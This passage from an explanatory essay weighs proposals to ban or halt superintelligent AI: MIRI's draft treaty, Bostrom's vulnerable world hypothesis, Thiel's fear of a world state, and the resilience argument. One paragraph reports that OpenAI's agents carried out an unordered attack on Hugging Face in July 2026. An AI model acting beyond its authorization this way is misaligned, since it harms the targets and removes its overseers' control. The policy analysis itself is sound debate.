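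Restrictions on research, the most intrusive part of the plan, are meant to keep the limits on training computation effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring home computers, or else stop the research that makes training more efficient, and MIRI chose the latter. Governments would check compliance through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the relevant skills.

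An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. Both countries would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto a decision by the technical body that handles inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could immediately change the compute limits or the boundaries of forbidden research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Inspectors could not take data away from a training site, and the technical body would have to log its access to sensitive material.

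Most of these safeguards protect governments from one another. They would do little for a researcher in Boston or Shanghai whose work the technical body had forbidden, because researchers have no veto. Scher and colleagues say that narrow legal authority and transparency could limit abuse inside each country, but leave the details to national governments, including China's one-party government.

Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. If one of them tried to build ASI anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. The halt would have no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving AI alignment problems and governments have strong controls on misuse.

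### Bostrom's case for preventive power

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the most general argument for powers of this kind. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or gray, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

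Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that before physicists worked it out. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 bombers, and ordinary police work would not catch them all in time.

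His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide variety of motives. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. To leave that condition, governments might need policing good enough to stop almost anyone, global institutions strong enough to stop any state, or both.

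Today's frontier AI is more like a race between states than the homemade bomb, since only a few companies and countries can afford to compete. Controlling it requires agreement among governments more than surveillance of everyone, so MIRI can concentrate on chips and specialists. As training becomes cheaper, the problem becomes more like the homemade bomb. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research are meant to prevent that, so that governments never have a reason to monitor the whole population.

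To show what nearly perfect policing might involve, Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones while officials watched for signs of danger. He warned that such surveillance could help a despot stay in power, and that a global government could go wrong with no rival left to correct it. Even a system built only for emergencies would carry a risk he called "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler could switch it on. He suggested designing the system so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use it. He treated the hypothesis as a serious possibility and thought it gave a reason for stronger global governance, though other considerations might outweigh that reason.

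### Thiel's fear of a single world state

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, fears a world government set up to control AI more than he fears AI itself. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he used the biblical figure of the Antichrist to describe a tyrant who takes power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising safety. He said that frightened people once asked for a United Nations strong enough to control nuclear weapons, and now ask for global control of computing. In his view, a government able to check every computer for dangerous AI would be a single world state, with no other country to escape to. He also expected such a state to bring stagnation, which he already considers a serious danger.

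He described how this could happen without a treaty. Other countries often defer to the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactors, so an American agency can end up setting rules for much of the world. A country can stop deferring to a foreign regulator, but it could not safely stop complying with MIRI's agreement, because the members would treat an independent ASI project as a threat to everyone.

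MIRI's draft would leave two rival governments in place, each able to block the other, so it would not create a world state as Thiel describes it. The difference might seem small to a country such as India or Brazil, however, because foreign governments would decide which models its companies could train. In the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Donald Trump raised a similar objection at the United Nations, opposing a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

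Thiel's argument shows that fear can help a tyrant, but not how likely that is. People have feared nuclear war for about 80 years without creating a world government. Douthat pointed out that the tools of companies such as Palantir would help the tyrant Thiel fears. That raises a fair question about Thiel's investments, but it doesn't affect whether a global ban would be dangerous.

### Resilience instead of restriction

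Narayanan and Kapoor, who had opposed licensing in 2023, wrote in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions take time to reorganize around a new technology. They do not expect a sudden jump to uncontrollable superintelligence. If they are right, drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do harm without any benefit.

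Narayanan and Kapoor argue, as they did in 2023, that limiting powerful AI to a few actors creates single points of failure, because everyone who relies on the same models is exposed to the same flaws. If someone steals a restricted model, society will also have had little practice defending against it. They prefer resilience, the ability to absorb attacks and accidents that nobody predicted. That means many independent defenders, better software security, and protection at the places where attacks do damage.

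This argument works best against rules that let a few companies keep a technology and deny it to everyone else. Under a complete halt, nobody would have the most dangerous models. But the halt might itself become a single point of failure, because if a secret project broke it, the rest of the world would have no experience of such AI.

Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favor the attacker so heavily that resilience is not enough. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have the new tools before defenders finish their repairs. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview gives some support to both sides, because Anthropic restricted access in order to build resilience, by giving selected organizations time to repair their software.

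In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out an attack that no person had ordered. This makes it harder to assume that ordinary management will keep AI under control, but it does not show that superintelligence is near. Narayanan and Kapoor could also point out that Hugging Face, the victim, used an open-weight model to investigate.

### Which objections the replies meet

Advocates of a halt often cite arms control, a reply that addresses the fear of state power. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of about 1,400 cameras. Under the START I treaty, American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits to each other's weapons sites. Governments accepted this monitoring without forming a world state, so Thiel is wrong if he thinks strict inspection must lead to one.

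The comparison with arms control has limits. Missiles have few civilian uses, while the chips that train AI also run business software and scientific models. The main arms treaties required counting weapons and inspecting factories, but not interviewing thousands of scientists about their ideas. Nuclear controls also failed to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring weapons. Scher and colleagues concede that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to such measures, and they believe that even one artificial superintelligence would be too many. Inspectors enforcing a treaty that cannot tolerate a single failure would be under constant pressure to look further, and the comparison with arms control does not address that part of Thiel's worry.

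A second reply is that a ban would restrict the leading companies most. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to abandon the research they spend the most on, and they could be dissolved under the Sanders–Casar bill if they refused. This is a good answer to the charge that safety laws are a scheme to protect incumbents, but it does not address concern about officials' power, which grows just as much whether the companies they restrict are rich or poor.

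It also only partly answers the concern about incumbents. MIRI's upper limit would stop a startup or university that had $1.4 million to spend on a training run, while companies that already own stronger models could keep selling them without competition from better ones. A halt would therefore protect the leaders' current products even as it kept them from building new ones. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded would provide some competition, but nobody could improve them much.

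Supporters' most ambitious reply to the objection about state power is that, although a ban gives governments dangerous authority, superintelligence controlled by a few executives would concentrate power more than any ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence if it obeyed its makers. Sen. Bernie Sanders makes the same point about "AI oligarchs" in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

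A reader who doubts that ASI is possible soon has no reason to accept that trade, because it would give the government new powers to prevent executives from gaining a power that the reader doesn't expect them to have. The reply also works only if governments obey the ban. MIRI's draft forbids both states and companies to build ASI, but it gives foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that are sensitive for national security. If a military project could be hidden in one of those facilities, the agreement would shift the danger from a company to a government.

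Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project offer a reason to think that a ban would be harder to capture than the testing Amodei wants. According to Common Dreams, they argued that regulators cannot reliably judge each model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". A fixed limit addresses both objections because it leaves less to negotiate and restrains officials as well as lobbyists. The argument supports MIRI's compute limits more than the Sanders–Casar bill, which depends on judgments about what a system can do. Even under MIRI's proposal, though, officials could change the limits.

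### Power, cost and support

Both proposals strongly support the critics' claim about the state. Officials could stop research, disable working systems and, under the American bill, seek prison sentences, all to prevent a harm that has not occurred. The July incidents give Congress a reason to regulate how companies contain their models, but the case for a permanent ban on ASI still depends on a forecast.

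A halt would harm many people outside the AI companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up benefits from better AI, hurt financial markets and surrender the American lead. Casar says his bill would leave most AI alone, and he is enthusiastic about using AI in medicine. A hospital could keep the tools it has, but if a better diagnostic system required a more advanced general model, patients would have to wait for it.

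Incumbents did not ask for either proposal, though a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Support is limited even among safety advocates. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Charlie Bullock of LawAI said the only federal bill Anthropic had backed was an industry draft from October, which would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. If he is right, Anthropic's lobbying was closer to capture that weakens rules than to a campaign for a ban.

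The Sanders–Casar bill is still in committee, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency between governments. The later stages would be hard to reverse, because as training got cheaper, governments would have to keep lowering the limits and forbidding more research for the halt to work. Their power would grow even if no official wanted more of it, which is a different cause of growth from the one Higgs described.
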